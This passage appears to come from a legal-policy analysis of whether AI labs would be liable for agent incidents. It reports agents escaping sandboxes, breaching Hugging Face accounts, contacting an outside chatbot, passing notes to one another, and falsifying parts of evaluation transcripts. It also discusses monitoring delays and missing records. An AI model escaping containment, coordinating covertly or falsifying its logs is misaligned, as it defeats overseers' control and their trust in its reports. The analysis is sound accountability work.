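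Anthropic's incident sounds less alarming than OpenAI's, but it would be harder to defend because Anthropic's models did not have to defeat a barrier, as OpenAI's agents did. Checking whether a supposedly closed environment can reach the internet takes minutes and requires no understanding of how an AI model thinks. Under the Home Office's fraud guidance, a company is expected to do due diligence on those who provide services for it. A written agreement about who would seal the environment, followed by a test, would have been an ordinary precaution.

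Anthropic could argue, as Tesco did, that it had a sound system and that one person had made a mistake. To prove this, it would need to produce its agreement with its partner and show what checks its staff normally carried out. The number of intrusions would count against it, as would the failure to notice them until the company went back to look. It would deserve some credit for looking, but it did so only after the harm had occurred.

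Slabe's offence would not cover the partner, even if the mistake was mostly the partner's, because it had not developed the models. Responsibility is also unclear when a government runs the test. OpenAI has described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet. The Institute had not told the agents explicitly how they could use their internet access, and identified this as a possible contributing cause. If those actions had done serious harm, possibly neither organisation would have committed the offence, because OpenAI had developed the model but the Institute was using it.

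Whether a failure counts as carelessness or unexpected behaviour also depends on when it happens. In May, OpenAI was surprised to find agents passing notes to one another. By 7 July this was a known problem, and ordinary diligence required preparing for it.

### The incident of 20 September

By September OpenAI had its 30-minute rule for pausing work after an alert, which Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August. According to California's complaint, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

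There would be no trial, because contacting a chatbot seems to have harmed nobody. The incident would matter as evidence if something worse happened later.

If the agent had instead used the two hours to damage a stranger's systems badly enough to meet the threshold, OpenAI could point to an improvement, since it had taken eight days to notice anything in July and only minutes in September. It would still be in a worse position than in July, because it had made the 30-minute rule to prevent this kind of harm and, on California's account, had not followed it. In late August it had written that it was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff did not respond. The prosecutor would ask why frontier training continued without one.

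OpenAI could argue that the delay made no difference. In July the agents took about 30 hours to go from finding usable Hugging Face accounts to running commands on its servers, so stopping them 90 minutes sooner might not have mattered. That argument would be reasonable for a similar attack but risky to rely on with a more capable model. OpenAI would also need to show when its staff received the alert and what they were doing for those two hours.

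### Documents the public has not seen

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. Senator Josh Hawley, who sent the company 16 questions, called it reckless to have continued testing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Both judgements rest on summaries of events. A court would need the records made at the time:

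- **The late-May observation:** what the team wrote down, and whom it told.
- **The advice of 27 June:** who decided that the test need not stop, and whether anyone more senior reviewed the decision.
- **The restart on 7 July:** who approved it, and any assessment of whether the agents would try again.
- **The sandbox tests:** what the testers tried, and whether they used a model as capable as the one that escaped.
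- **The internal policies** that California says OpenAI did not follow.
- **The full list of incidents.** OpenAI had publicly reported 27 by the time California sued, according to IBTimes UK, out of the more than 80 it had acknowledged to the state.
- **Hugging Face's costs**, without which nobody can apply a financial threshold.

Some of this evidence may be hard to get. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, so it might claim that CrowdStrike's working papers are privileged. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 of them verbatim.

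The court would also need an expert to examine the agents' logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it describes these agents as often unreliable. The expert would therefore have to compare a sample of the transcripts with network records that the agents could not have altered.

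California complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. California has to prove its case in the lawsuit, so missing records could help OpenAI. Under Slabe's offence, OpenAI would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable, which it could not do without producing the records of 27 June and 7 July.
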